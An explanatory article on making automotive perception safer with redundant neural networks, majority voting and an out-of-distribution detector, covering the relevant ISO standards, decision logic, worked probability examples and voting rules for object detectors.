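# Redundant neural networks, majority voting and an out-of-distribution detector as a safety architecture for automotive perception

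## Why would a car need more than one neural network to see the road?

Automotive perception is the part of a driver-assistance or automated driving system that turns raw sensor data into a description of the car's surroundings. In many current designs, much of this is done by a deep neural network (DNN), a many-layered model that learns from examples to produce outputs such as labelled objects. A DNN can make mistakes even when nothing in it is broken. One proposed safeguard is to run several DNNs on the same scene and have conventional software, the voter, accept an output only when more than half of them agree on it. Voting is an old method of building reliable computers from unreliable parts, but a learned component can fail in a way that voting does not catch. A separate out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is therefore added to raise an alarm when the input is unlike the networks' training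 data.

### What perception hands to the planner

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) uses the usual division of an automated car's software into sensing, perception, planning and control. The perception module takes camera images and produces either a list of detected objects or a segmentation map, which labels each pixel as road, vehicle, person and so on. In this arrangement, the planner chooses a path and a speed from that output without going back to the image, so if a pedestrian is missing from the list, the planner treats the lane as empty.

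A perception system can give the planner wrong information in two basic ways. It can miss a real object, which engineers call a false negative, or report an object that isn't there, called a phantom or false positive. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) gives an example of a false positive in which an automatic emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard, putting the car in danger from the traffic behind.

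Pavlitska and her co-authors judge missing a real object to be more dangerous than detecting a false one. They associate a miss with fatal injury, but note that a driver can possibly regain control after a false detection. Regaining control becomes less likely as drivers stop watching the road. Developers cannot simply tune a network to avoid misses, because a detector scores each candidate object and reports those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold recovers some missed pedestrians but also produces more false detections.

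### Confident errors

It would help if the score fell whenever the network was out of its depth. Often it does not, and the arithmetic shows why. A common way to turn a network's raw scores z into percentages is the softmax formula, in which the share of class k is

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(K))].

Suppose a network has only three classes, car, pedestrian and cyclist, and the camera sees a mattress lying in the lane. If the raw scores are 8, 2 and 1, the formula gives "car" 99.7 per cent. The shares must add up to one, and they compare the classes only with each other. No term in the formula measures how familiar the image is. Designers can add a background class or score each class separately, but training still constrains the scores only on images like those in the training set. Pavlitska and colleagues give the example of pedestrians or cars floating in mid-air,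 which DNNs can report with high confidence even though the output violates physical laws.

With ordinary software, an engineer could look for such an error in the code. A rule such as "brake if the gap is under 20 metres" sits on a particular line, which a reviewer can compare with the written requirement. The developer of a DNN picks examples and writes a training procedure, which then sets a great many numerical weights. No single weight stands for "pedestrian", and a reviewer has no complete written definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels to compare the weights with. The lack of such a definition is largely why developers turned to learning. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) write in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* that machine learning systems may therefore react unpredictably to new events and behave inconsistently on similar inputs.

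That leaves testing, which is also limited. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety method behind BMW's first system that lets the driver look away from the road. It gives the example of a requirement to detect any pedestrian within 50 metres, with an error of at most 1 metre in the distance along the road. Current perception systems cannot meet this requirement with certainty. Intensive testing will always find violations, and although engineers can improve the system, they can never be sure it will meet the requirement under a new combination of conditions.

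More and better training data helps, but Pavlitska and her co-authors distinguish limitations that come from "nurture", such as biased data or poor labels, from those that come from the "nature" of the networks and are much harder to remove. If any single network will still make some errors, the remaining option is to build a system that tolerates them.

### Triple redundancy and its assumption

Computer engineers faced a similar problem when their components were valves and relays. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann treated error as an essential part of how a machine works, not as an outside accident. One of his building blocks was the "majority organ", whose output follows the majority of its inputs. Ten years later, Lyons and Vanderkulk applied two-out-of-three voting at a low level inside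 a computer in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*. They allowed for imperfect voting circuits and checked their formulas against simulated component failures on an IBM 704. Spacecraft designers also adopted the method, and a NASA guide calls triple modular redundancy with majority voting a popular scheme.

The gain is easy to calculate. Let each of three units fail with probability p, independently of the others. The vote goes wrong when exactly two fail, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or when all three do, which has probability p³. The sum is 3p² − 2p³. If p is one in a thousand, the voted result fails about three times in a million. (If p is one half, voting gains nothing, and above that it makes matters worse.)

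Werling and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a car with a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner) and a radar, which brakes when at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In their made-up test of 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Because no misses in 1,000 does not prove a miss rate of zero, the calculation adds one miss and two encounters to each record, giving 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The chance that at least two sensors miss together is then about 1.1 in 100,000. To support the same figure by testing only the car as a whole, engineers would need about 100,000 stops without a failure, a hundred times as many encounters. Two-out-of-three voting also treats missed pedestrians and false alarms evenly, since one sensor alone can neither prevent braking for a real pedestrian nor trigger it for an imaginary one.

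All of this depends on the sensors failing independently. Werling and colleagues assume they do "in this first analysis" because the three sensors work on different physical principles. Software engineers had already learned that an assumption of independence can fail completely, since three copies of a program contain the same bug and produce the same wrong answer on the same input. They responded with N-version programming, in which separate teams write different programs from one specification and a voter compares the results.

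Three copies of a trained network have the same weights, so they compute the same output from the same image. If one misses the cyclist, all three do, and the voter receives a unanimous wrong answer. The failure probability therefore stays at one in a thousand instead of falling to three in a million. If the copies run on separate chips, voting can correct an error caused by a corrupted memory cell in one of them, but it can't correct errors the network learned in training.

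This is called common-cause failure, in which one event or root cause makes several parts fail at once. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018), the vocabulary volume of the functional safety standard, illustrates one variety with two processors that run in step while a comparator checks their outputs. The comparator misses an error only if both processors fail in exactly the same way. Identical failures are very unlikely in two circuits with random defects but normal in two copies of one network.

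An N-version system for perception therefore needs different models, or one model on different inputs. Even then, the networks may make the same errors, because they may have been trained on the same images or receive their input through the same wet lens, so the overlap in their errors has to be measured. When the networks make the same error, the voter cannot detect it, because it only checks whether they agree. An OOD detector instead checks whether the input resembles the training data.

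### Three documents for one wet evening

Three ISO documents cover the safety of such a system. If a car fails to brake for a pedestrian in the rain because water in a connector has corrupted the camera signal, that is a malfunction and falls under ISO 26262. If every part works as built but the network does not find the pedestrian through the spray, the case falls under ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800 adds questions specific to AI, such as how much rain the training set contained and how the developers tested the network.

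ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, including random hardware failures and systematic faults such as software bugs. It grades the rigour of the necessary measures from A to D, with D the strictest. The standard assumes that the function is safe if it works as specified. Werling and colleagues point out that, unless the specification says the car should slow for a bad road surface, driving into a pothole at full speed is not a malfunction. A third edition is in preparation. The draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* went to a twelve-week ballot on October 14, 2026, and its scope still excludes the systems' nominal performance.

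ISO 21448 fills that gap by addressing the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It provides four terms that matter for the rest of the design.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions, including weather, in which the automated function is meant to work. For BMW's Personal Pilot L3, these include motorway traffic jams and speeds of up to 60 km/h. A functional insufficiency is a limit of performance or specification that can cause a hazard even though nothing is broken, such as a camera whose range is too short to detect a stopped lorry in time. A triggering condition is an external circumstance that turns such a limit into hazardous behaviour. In the emergency-braking case, it is whatever feature of that stretch of highway makes the system mistake the road sign for a vehicle.

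Fallback is the response when perception cannot be trusted. If ice blocks a sensor, for example, the car may switch to a simpler perception path, slow down or stop. ISO also counts a driver's response as fallback, and who must respond depends on the level of automation. At Level 2, the driver watches the road throughout. At Level 3, the system drives, but a user must be ready to take over. At Level 4, the system must reach a safe condition on its own.

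The abbreviations ODD and OOD look alike but mean different things. The operational design domain (ODD) is a written specification of the conditions in which a car may drive, whereas the training data determines what is out of distribution (OOD). Heavy rain at night can be within a car's ODD even if its networks were trained on hardly any examples of it. The car is then allowed to drive in conditions that its networks handle poorly.

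ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the most recent of the three documents and adapts the two older standards to AI. It is a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), which ranks below a full International Standard. It focuses on machine learning without going into the details of DNNs, and it includes a method for deriving safety requirements for AI systems. It applies both to AI that performs a driving function and to AI that serves as a safety mechanism, so a learned OOD detector needs its own safety argument, as do the networks it monitors.

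ISO/PAS 8800 is still in force, but ISO decided on February 10, 2026 to revise it. An earlier plan to split the specification into parts, including *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, ended in March. On October 7 the responsible committee instead registered two projects for full International Standards, both of which are at the beginning of the process. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* is for definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* is for general requirements. Work began in June on a companion report, which DIN, the German standards institute, lists as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*. ISO also decided in October 2025 to revise ISO 21448.

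Not everyone is convinced by the division of labour. ISO concedes that a functional insufficiency could be considered a kind of systematic fault, but keeps the two apart because they call for different measures. Werling and colleagues reply that much of the development work is the same, and that two frameworks require extra effort and can leave gaps in responsibility. They recommend their own unified framework, but their most practical complaint does not depend on it. Someone has to translate an acceptable accident risk for the whole car into an acceptable error rate for each component. By their account, ISO 21448 calls for this step at Level 3 and above but is vague about how to do it, and ISO/PAS 8800 assumes it has already been done.

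## How do the networks, the voter and the detector work together?

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h along a town street with a cyclist 40 metres ahead. Its camera delivers 30 frames per second, so the car moves just under half a metre between frames. For each frame, the perception software must either give the planner a description of the street or signal that it has no reliable one.

Conventional software first checks the image. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) describes a camera system for traffic signs whose pre-processing step evens out light levels and removes sensor noise. This step can also reject an image that is too dark, too noisy or spoiled by dead pixels, which can trigger a safe state for the whole vehicle. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig,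 Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) places a similar "input guard", which checks the format, range and integrity of the sensor data, in front of AI models that forecast how leaking hydrogen spreads inside a ship. Checks like these find damaged data, but they accept a sharp, well-exposed image of an overturned lorry.

The frame then goes to three DNNs and, in parallel, to the OOD detector. Each network produces a list of objects. The voter matches entries that refer to the same object across the three lists and accepts an object if at least two networks report it. The detector scores how unfamiliar the frame is and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. Finally, the decision logic, which is also conventional software, combines the vote with the alarm and either passes the accepted list to the planner or starts the fallback.

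### The decision table

Three votes on a yes-or-no question always produce a majority. If the question has more than two possible answers, all three networks can disagree, for example when one reports a cyclist, another a pedestrian and the third a motorcycle. There is also no majority when one network has no usable vote and the other two disagree. The table gives a cautious policy for a car at Level 3 or 4, which engineers would adjust to the vehicle and its ODD.

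| Vote | No OOD alarm | OOD alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Three to none | Accept the output and drive normally. | Slow down gently. Start the fallback if the alarm lasts for several frames. |
| Two to one | Accept the majority's output. Keep the minority's report as a tentative object and check it in the next frames. | Start the fallback. Until it takes effect, leave room for any object that even one network reports. |
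| No majority | Treat the disputed object as an obstacle of unknown type. Start the fallback if the next few frames do not settle the matter. | Start the fallback at once. |

Normally, the three networks agree and the detector raises no alarm, and the car has to act on their vote or it could not drive. Agreement is harder to interpret when the detector does raise an alarm, because the networks may all make the same error on an unfamiliar image, whereas on familiar images their agreement is good evidence that they are right. Most alarms in this cell of the table will still be false, since the networks handle most frames correctly. Hawkins points out that needless stops can provoke sudden overtaking and rear-end collisions, so the table specifies a gentle response first.

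Waiting for ten frames delays the alarm by a third of a second, in which the car travels 4.6 metres. The wait filters out alarms caused by a single odd frame, but not those with a persistent cause, such as a dirty lens, which keeps the score high in every frame.

When the vote is two to one without an alarm, the majority is usually right, but missing a real object can be more serious than reporting a false one. If two networks report an empty lane and the third reports a cyclist, plain majority voting discards the cyclist. Keeping the minority's report as a tentative object lets the planner leave more room without braking hard for what may be a false detection. Mc Guire, Allende and Hernández (2024) go further and treat any disagreement among many weak models as a sign that the input is out of distribution. Under their rule, a two-to-one vote would itself raise an alarm, but an error shared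 by all the models would not.

Without a majority, the voter has no output to accept. In the cyclist example, however, all three networks agree that something is there, and the planner can avoid an object without knowing its type. If the detector raises an alarm, the planner can no longer be sure of avoiding the object, because all three networks may have misjudged its position or size.

The right fallback depends on what caused the alarm as well as on the level of automation. A simpler perception path helps only if the same cause does not affect it. If water on the camera lens caused the alarm, radar is a better fallback than a smaller network fed by the same camera.

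The voter and the detector catch different errors. Suppose one network misses the cyclist because its training left it poor at recognising partly hidden bicycles. If the other two networks find the cyclist, the voter corrects the error, and the detector should not flag the image because the street scene is ordinary. With the overturned lorry, all three networks may report an empty road, and then only the detector can catch the error. Some errors get past both checks, for example when all three networks miss a pedestrian in dark clothes on a street that closely resembles the training images.

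### Where to put the detector

The detector can act at three points, and each has a different effect on the number of votes the voter can use.

If a single out-of-distribution detector checks each frame before all the networks, the voter receives either three votes or none. When the detector raises an alarm, the networks need not run on that frame, which saves computing time, but the detector's own running time delays every frame it lets through. One false alarm removes all three votes, and if the detector misses an unfamiliar image, all three networks process it. The detector also runs too early to take account of how the networks vote.

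With one detector per network, an alarm withdraws only that network's vote, so the voter may have three, two, one or no votes left. This arrangement makes most sense when the networks have different inputs, such as a camera and a lidar, or when each detector reads the internal values of its own network. If each detector raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary frames, independently of the others, the voter has all three votes on 97.03 per cent of those frames, two on 2.94 per cent and fewer than two on 0.03 per cent. A single detector for all three networks, with the same false-alarm rate, would leave no votes on 1 per cent. Separate detectors have less of an advantage if they raise their alarms together, as they may when something covers the lens.

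If detectors can withdraw votes, the system needs a rule for counting the votes that remain. It can still require two matching votes. Withdrawing a vote can then turn a wrong result into no result, but it can never turn one answer into another, because any answer with two matching votes after the withdrawal also had them before. Alternatively, the system can require more than half of the remaining votes. If two networks miss the cyclist and their detectors both raise alarms, the third network's correct report then wins because it is the only vote left. But if the detectors withdraw two correct votes, a single wrong vote wins. Requiring two matching votes is safer for a car with a sound fallback, because it rules out acting on a vote that no other network confirms.

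If the check comes after the voter, all three votes count and the check accepts or rejects only the result. Aircraft engineers use a related design, where a monitor watches a complex function. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson et al., 2023) explains that the monitor can either disconnect the function's output or mark it as invalid for the systems that use it. The paper adds that this design implicitly assumes that losing the function is less serious than receiving a wrong output from it. A moving car satisfies that assumption only while its fallback works, because the car must keep perceiving the road.

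If the same detector examines the same image, it rejects the same frames whether it is used as a gate or as a check after the voter. After the voter, the vote is already known, so the decision logic can react more strongly to an alarm when the networks are split. The table above relies on this. The detector can still run at the same time as the networks, which keeps the delay small.

Fenn and colleagues also write that, in the monitor design, aircraft engineers can usually assign the strictest assurance requirements to a simple monitor and less strict ones to the complex function. If that function is learned, a simple range check may not be enough, and each addition to the monitor makes it harder to verify. An OOD detector is usually learned or statistical, so it isn't well suited to be the simple, easily verified monitor.

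Engineers also have to choose which processor runs each part. *SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026) describes a design tool that selects safety architectures and assigns their parts to processor cores. The paper states that a checker covers random hardware faults in the core running the checked function only if the checker runs on another core.

### The probability of an unsafe output

An output is unsafe in this design if the vote is wrong and no alarm stops it from reaching the planner as a trusted result. The probability is

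P(unsafe output) = P(vote wrong) × P(no alarm, given vote wrong).

This is the ordinary rule for the probability of two events occurring together, so it does not require the events to be independent. It does assume that every alarm leads to a fallback that works. If the vote is wrong on one frame in a thousand and the detector raises an alarm on 90 per cent of those frames, one frame in ten thousand yields an unsafe output.

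The second factor is the rate of missed alarms among the images on which the vote is wrong, which are few and unusual. The detector's published score can differ widely from this rate, because developers usually measure how well the detector separates familiar from unfamiliar images in a mixed set. An invented test drive of 100,000 frames shows how large the difference can be.

| Frames | Total | Vote wrong | Wrong, with alarm | Wrong, no alarm |
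|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 2,000 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Familiar | 98,000 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| All | 100,000 | 100 | 30 | 70 |

Suppose the detector raises an alarm on 1,900 of the 2,000 unfamiliar frames, or 95 per cent. An engineer who used the remaining 5 per cent as the second factor would expect 5 unsafe outputs in 100,000 frames, but the true number is 70. Part of the gap comes from the 40 familiar-looking frames on which the networks fail. The rest arises because, in this example, the detector does worst on the unfamiliar frames that the networks get wrong. That is plausible whenever the detector relies on the same image features as the networks.

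The example also shows why false alarms are so common. If the detector raises an alarm on 1 per cent of the familiar frames, it produces about 2,880 alarms in total, of which only 30 stop a wrong output. Another 1,870 occur on frames that are unfamiliar but on which the vote was right, so they count as false alarms even though the detector has correctly identified the images as unfamiliar. A better detector of unfamiliar images would therefore not remove them.

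To measure the second factor, engineers have to collect frames on which the vote was wrong and count those on which the detector raised no alarm. Better networks and a better voter make wrong votes rarer, so it takes more driving to collect enough of these frames. The estimate also goes out of date when the developers change a network. A new network may eliminate errors on which the three used to disagree but leave the errors they share, and the detector may perform quite differently on those. New road conditions can also change the figure. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls for methods that handle novel situations, including OOD data, throughout a system's lifecycle.

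### Several detectors with a vote of their own

If a single detector misses too many wrong outputs, one remedy is to add more detectors. Pitale, Abbaspour and Upadhyay (2024), in *Inherent Diverse Redundant Safety Mechanisms for AI-based Software Elements in Automotive Applications*, propose that several detection mechanisms vote on whether the input to a network can be trusted, not on what is on the road. In the design above, this vote would select the column of the decision table, and the vote among the three DNNs would still select the row.

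Pitale and colleagues look for mechanisms that run while the car is driving, are part of the AI software, and supply an extra output that a simple voter can compare with the others. They accept three. One is a reject class, an additional label for inputs that fit none of the known classes. The other two, isolation forest and local outlier factor, are statistical tests for unusual data that can be applied to the values inside the network.

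Pitale and colleagues rule out the softmax percentages because these are a basic part of the classifier and can be high for a wrong answer. They exclude temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant before the softmax step, for a similar reason. With a constant of 2, the mattress that scored 99.7 per cent as a car would score 92.6 per cent. The lower figure still comes from the same three raw scores, so it gives the voter no independent evidence. They also exclude the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the known classes. They say that it, too, works in the context of softmax and so can't serve as a redundant mechanism by itself. This last exclusion is disputable, because a developer could apply a threshold directly to the distance and get the same kind of yes-or-no answer that the local outlier factor gives.

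Pitale and colleagues also find two broader groups of detectors unsuitable. Detectors of distribution shift compare the statistics of current data with those of the training data and can show that a network needs retraining, but they provide no additional diagnostic output for the voter. The paper reaches the same conclusion about detectors of adversarial perturbations, which look for deliberate manipulation of the input, and adds that these detectors are likely to alter the architecture of the surrounding AI system.

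Three methods of estimating uncertainty are classed as "may be". Monte Carlo dropout runs a network repeatedly with parts of it switched off, and needs tens or hundreds of runs for a dependable estimate. Bayesian neural networks use probability distributions in place of fixed weights, and deep ensembles combine the predictions of several models. All three need a lot of computing power and memory, and their results may need further processing before a voter can use them. A car with three DNNs already uses much of the computing power and memory that an ensemble needs, so it could use the disagreement among them as one of the detection votes.

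Pitale and colleagues compare two rules for combining three mechanisms. One-out-of-three voting flags an input if any mechanism flags it, and two-out-of-three voting flags it if at least two do. Suppose each mechanism misses 10 per cent of the inputs it should flag, wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, and errs independently of the other two mechanisms. One-out-of-three voting then misses 0.1 per cent and wrongly flags 2.97 per cent, while two-out-of-three voting misses 2.8 per cent and wrongly flags 0.03 per cent. Pitale and colleagues list a high miss rate as the limitation of two-out-of-three voting, but in this example the rate is high only compared with one-out-of-three voting and is well below the 10 per cent of a single mechanism.

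They recommend one-out-of-three voting where missed detections are unacceptable and two-out-of-three voting where needless interventions are the greater concern. Their example of majority voting blurs this distinction, because the system may treat an input as unfamiliar when one mechanism strongly flags it but the other two classify it as familiar. That is one-out-of-three voting, or at least a vote weighted by confidence. They also suggest training an AI algorithm to choose between the rules according to the situation, but the safety argument would then have to cover another learned component.

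The weak point is the assumption that the mechanisms fail independently. Pitale and colleagues argue that the mechanisms are diverse because they use different mathematical expressions. In their example design, however, the statistical monitor reads the intermediate layers of the same network that has the reject class in its output layer. If those layers produce nearly the same values for a mattress as for a car, different formulas applied to them may all give the wrong answer. Pitale and colleagues report no experiments and leave both testing and a detailed study of diversity to future work. Their proposal also concentrates on classifiers, whereas an object detector must estimate positions and sizes as well.

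### Architecture patterns in the standards

Combining a voter, a detector and a fallback closely follows general guidance on AI in safety systems. Part of clause 10 of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers architecture. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) summarised the report's three architectural patterns from a late draft.

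The first pattern is a back-up built with conventional techniques, which may perform less well but is safe. A detection mechanism switches to it when conditions become unsafe. In the second pattern, a supervisor restricts the AI to actions known to be safe. The third is redundancy, in which several machine learning components feed a voter or aggregator. In the draft, redundancy is for cases where neither a back-up nor safe limits exist. Flehmig and colleagues, who worked with the published report, describe the patterns as alternatives that can also be combined.

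The draft reserves redundancy for a class of tasks that often includes perception. As Ferreira and Guérin (2025) note, some essential perception tasks can only be solved with machine learning, so a conventional back-up can't always do the same job. A fallback avoids this problem by doing a simpler job, such as braking for anything the radar detects without having to identify it. The car design therefore combines redundant DNNs with a back-up, and the OOD detector switches between them.

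Flehmig and colleagues also combine the patterns, but under easier conditions. In their ship design, a monitoring component observes the inputs and internal processes of the AI models, a voting component aggregates the outputs, and a human supervisor can override the result. An independent, conventional emergency shutdown provides the actual protection, so a fault in the input guard or the monitor may cause unnecessary action without compromising safety. A car whose planner relies on the DNNs has no comparable shutdown to protect it after a missed alarm.

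Egawa and Mariani also list ways to make redundant components differ. Developers can use separate teams, labelling rules and training data, or formulate the problem differently for each network. They can also vary the sensors, hardware, self-checks and AI technology. Egawa and Mariani give no figures for how much each measure reduces shared errors.

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, observes that TR 5469 gives guidance but imposes no requirements, although courts may still treat it as a picture of good practice. Ladkin criticises its basic description of an AI subsystem, in which an algorithm queries a model and produces, for example, a prediction. This description doesn't fit adaptive flight control, where the output is a command to the actuators. The objection matters less for perception, whose output is an estimate of what is there. A multi-part successor is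 in development, and the comment period for the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* (2026), which contains application examples, closed on April 11.

Clause 6.4 of ISO/PAS 8800 is titled "Example architecture for an AI system". It takes up little more than a page, but ISO's free preview leaves out the text and any diagram. ISO's August 2024 draft of the specification adapts the redundancy patterns of TR 5469 to road vehicles, and its Annex G has separate headings for architectural redundancy and for OOD data. The annex is informative, so developers can choose other measures. According to Hawkins, though, they must argue that whatever combination they choose is effective. For a voter and a detector, that argument needs evidence on both factors in the formula.

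## How can object detectors vote on what is in an image?

Voting is simplest when each network gives one answer to one question, such as which traffic sign a cropped image shows. The voter then only has to count matching labels.

For an image of a whole street, the voter must first match the entries in the networks' lists that refer to the same object. Each entry has a class, a confidence score and a bounding box, the rectangle that encloses the object in the image. If network A lists four objects and network B lists five, the lists don't show which entries match. The boxes around the same cyclist also differ by a few pixels from one network to the next. A network that doesn't report an object casts no explicit vote against it. Its list just has no box there, either because the network found nothing or because its score fell slightly short of the threshold.

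### Matching the boxes

Casado-García and Heras, in *Ensemble Methods for Object Detection*, describe an algorithm that needs only the finished lists, so it works with any mix of detectors. It pools all the boxes and groups those that have the same class and overlap enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU(A, B) = area that A and B share ÷ total area that A and B cover.

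IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Casado-García and Heras require an IoU above 0.5 for two boxes to match. Suppose one network draws a box 60 pixels wide and 120 high around a cyclist, and another draws a box of the same size 15 pixels further right. The boxes share 5,400 pixels and together cover 9,000, so their IoU is 0.6 and they match. At a shift of 20 pixels, the IoU is exactly 0.5 and they no longer match. That shift is a third of the box's width, which for a distant pedestrian only 12 pixels wide is just 4 pixels, so two networks can both find the person and still not produce a match.

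A voting rule then keeps or discards each group based on how many boxes it contains. Finally, non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box in each accepted group and deletes the other boxes that overlap it.

Matching can introduce errors that none of the networks made. If one network labels a rider "cyclist" and another "pedestrian", their boxes go into separate groups with one vote each, even though both networks found somebody in the lane. A voter for a car could match boxes by position and then vote on the class, which would let it report an obstacle of unknown type. Matching can also merge objects that stand close together. Solovyev, Wang and Gabruseva (2019), in *Weighted boxes fusion*, use a photograph of racehorses to show that non-maximum suppression with a threshold of 0.5 can leave one box for several animals. Two cyclists riding side by side could be merged in the same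 way.

The algorithm also ignores which network each box came from, so two boxes from one network can count as two votes. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) describes a four-network lidar system that prevents this. Each network can contribute only one box to a match, and the voter accepts a car only if at least three networks contribute.

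### Three rules on one street

Casado-García and Heras compare three voting rules. The affirmative rule accepts every group, even one with a single box. The consensus rule accepts a group if more than half of the networks support it, and the unanimous rule requires all of them. The table applies the rules to an invented street with three real objects and two phantoms.

| What is there | Networks that report an object | Affirmative | Consensus | Unanimous |
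|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car | A, B, C | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Cyclist | A, B | Accept | Accept | Discard |
| Pedestrian half hidden by a van | C | Accept | Discard | Discard |
| Person on a poster (phantom) | A, C | Accept | Accept | Discard |
| Car reflected in a shop window (phantom) | B | Accept | Discard | Discard |

The affirmative rule misses nobody but reports both phantoms. The unanimous rule reports neither phantom but misses the cyclist and the pedestrian. Consensus misses the pedestrian and reports the person on the poster. Each rule makes two errors, as does each network alone, so on this street the choice of rule changes the kind of error but not the number.

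Casado-García and Heras measured the same trade-off with a network that had to find the pores in microscope images of leaves. They ran this single network on nine altered versions of each image, with changed colours, flips or rotations, and combined the nine results by voting.

| Method | Missed pores | Phantom pores |
|---|---|---|
| One run, no vote | 1,239 | 2,341 |
| Affirmative | 836 | 3,600 |
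| Consensus | 1,330 | 1,551 |
| Unanimous | 5,567 | 589 |

Consensus was worthwhile here, since it removed 790 phantoms and added 91 misses. It did less well on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, where networks were scored by mean average precision (mAP), the usual accuracy measure for object detectors. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the confidence threshold changes, and mAP is its mean over all classes, with 1 as a perfect score. The best single network scored 0.69. Combining the three best networks gave 0.77 under the affirmative rule, 0.71 under consensus and 0.61 under the unanimous rule. With all five networks, consensus scored 0.68, slightly less than the best network alone. Casado-García and Heras explain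 that these networks produced few phantoms but missed different objects, which favours the affirmative rule.

A car can use more than one voting rule at once. The decision table for the voter and the OOD detector applies the consensus rule to trusted objects and, in effect, the affirmative rule to tentative ones.

"Consensus" can mean two different rules when the number of networks is even. Casado-García and Heras require a majority, meaning more than half of the votes, while Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, accept half or more. With two networks, the majority rule needs both votes and is the same as the unanimous rule, as *Evaluating object detector ensembles for improving the robustness of artifact detection* (2022) notes for a pair of detectors in endoscopy. The half-or-more rule needs only one vote, so it is the same as the affirmative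 rule. With four networks, the majority rule needs three votes and the half-or-more rule needs two, so the latter can accept contradictory results. If two networks report a cyclist and two report a pedestrian in the same place, both detections pass, and the planner receives two objects where there is one.

### Coverage and certainty

A score such as mAP depends on the voting rule as well as on the networks. Nagao and Machida wanted to compare sets of networks before choosing a rule, so they defined two measures that need no vote. For each image, they list every real object and every phantom that at least one network reports. A network gets an item wrong if it misses a real object or reports a phantom. Then

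coverage = 1 − average over images of (items that every network gets wrong ÷ all items),

certainty = 1 − average over images of (items that at least one network gets wrong ÷ all items).

The invented street has five items. For each item, at least one network is right, so coverage is 1. The parked car is the only item that all three networks get right, so certainty is 0.2.

Nagao and Machida argue that the two measures bound the reliability of any voting rule. The upper bound holds because no rule can correct an error that all the networks share, and the lower bound holds because a sensible rule keeps every detection on which all the networks are correct. Each of the three rules gets three of the five items on the street right, or 0.6, which lies between the bounds. To reach the upper bound, a rule would have to pick a correct network for every object that at least one network gets right.

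The bounds apply to the share of items that the system gets right, not to mAP. Nagao and Machida's first network has a coverage and certainty of 0.806, which are equal for a single network, but its mAP is 0.522.

Coverage also cannot fall when a network joins the set, which is a weakness when comparing designs. The new network cannot add to the list of shared errors, and any phantoms it adds increase the total number of items. Suppose one network gets 8 of 10 items right and misses two real objects. A second network misses the same two objects, finds the others and adds ten phantoms. Coverage then rises from 0.8 to 0.9, although the pair finds nothing that the first network missed. Certainty falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Nagao and Machida advise designers to look at both numbers, but they describe the ideal as high coverage with sufficiently low certainty, and adding the noisy second network moves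 both numbers in that direction.

### Five networks and five cameras

To test the measures, Nagao and Machida recorded images in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that supplies the correct boxes automatically. They mounted five cameras at the front of a simulated car and took 2,000 images with each. In one experiment, they ran up to five networks on the central camera's images, adding them in the order YOLOv8n, RT-DETR, RetinaNet, FCOS and SSD. In the other, they ran only YOLOv8n, on images from one to five cameras.

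The table shows the results for different networks. Consensus here means half or more.

| Networks | Coverage | Certainty | Votes needed for consensus | mAP, affirmative | mAP, consensus | mAP, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 1 | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.522 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.725 | 1 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.521 |
| 3 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 2 | 0.584 | 0.560 | 0.481 |
| 4 | 0.950 | 0.667 | 2 | 0.588 | 0.609 | 0.493 |
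| 5 | 0.956 | 0.628 | 3 | 0.563 | 0.559 | 0.410 |

Coverage rose from 0.806 to 0.956 and certainty fell from 0.806 to 0.628. Most of the gain in coverage came from the second network, and the fifth added only 0.006.

The best single network, RetinaNet, had an mAP of 0.588. Three networks under consensus scored lower, at 0.560, and four scored higher, at 0.609. These results don't show that four is the right number, because the fourth network, FCOS, was the second best of the five, and the rule also loosened from two votes out of three to two out of four. Nagao and Machida did not test three out of four. The score fell to 0.559 when the weakest network, SSD, joined as the fifth and the rule tightened to three out of five.

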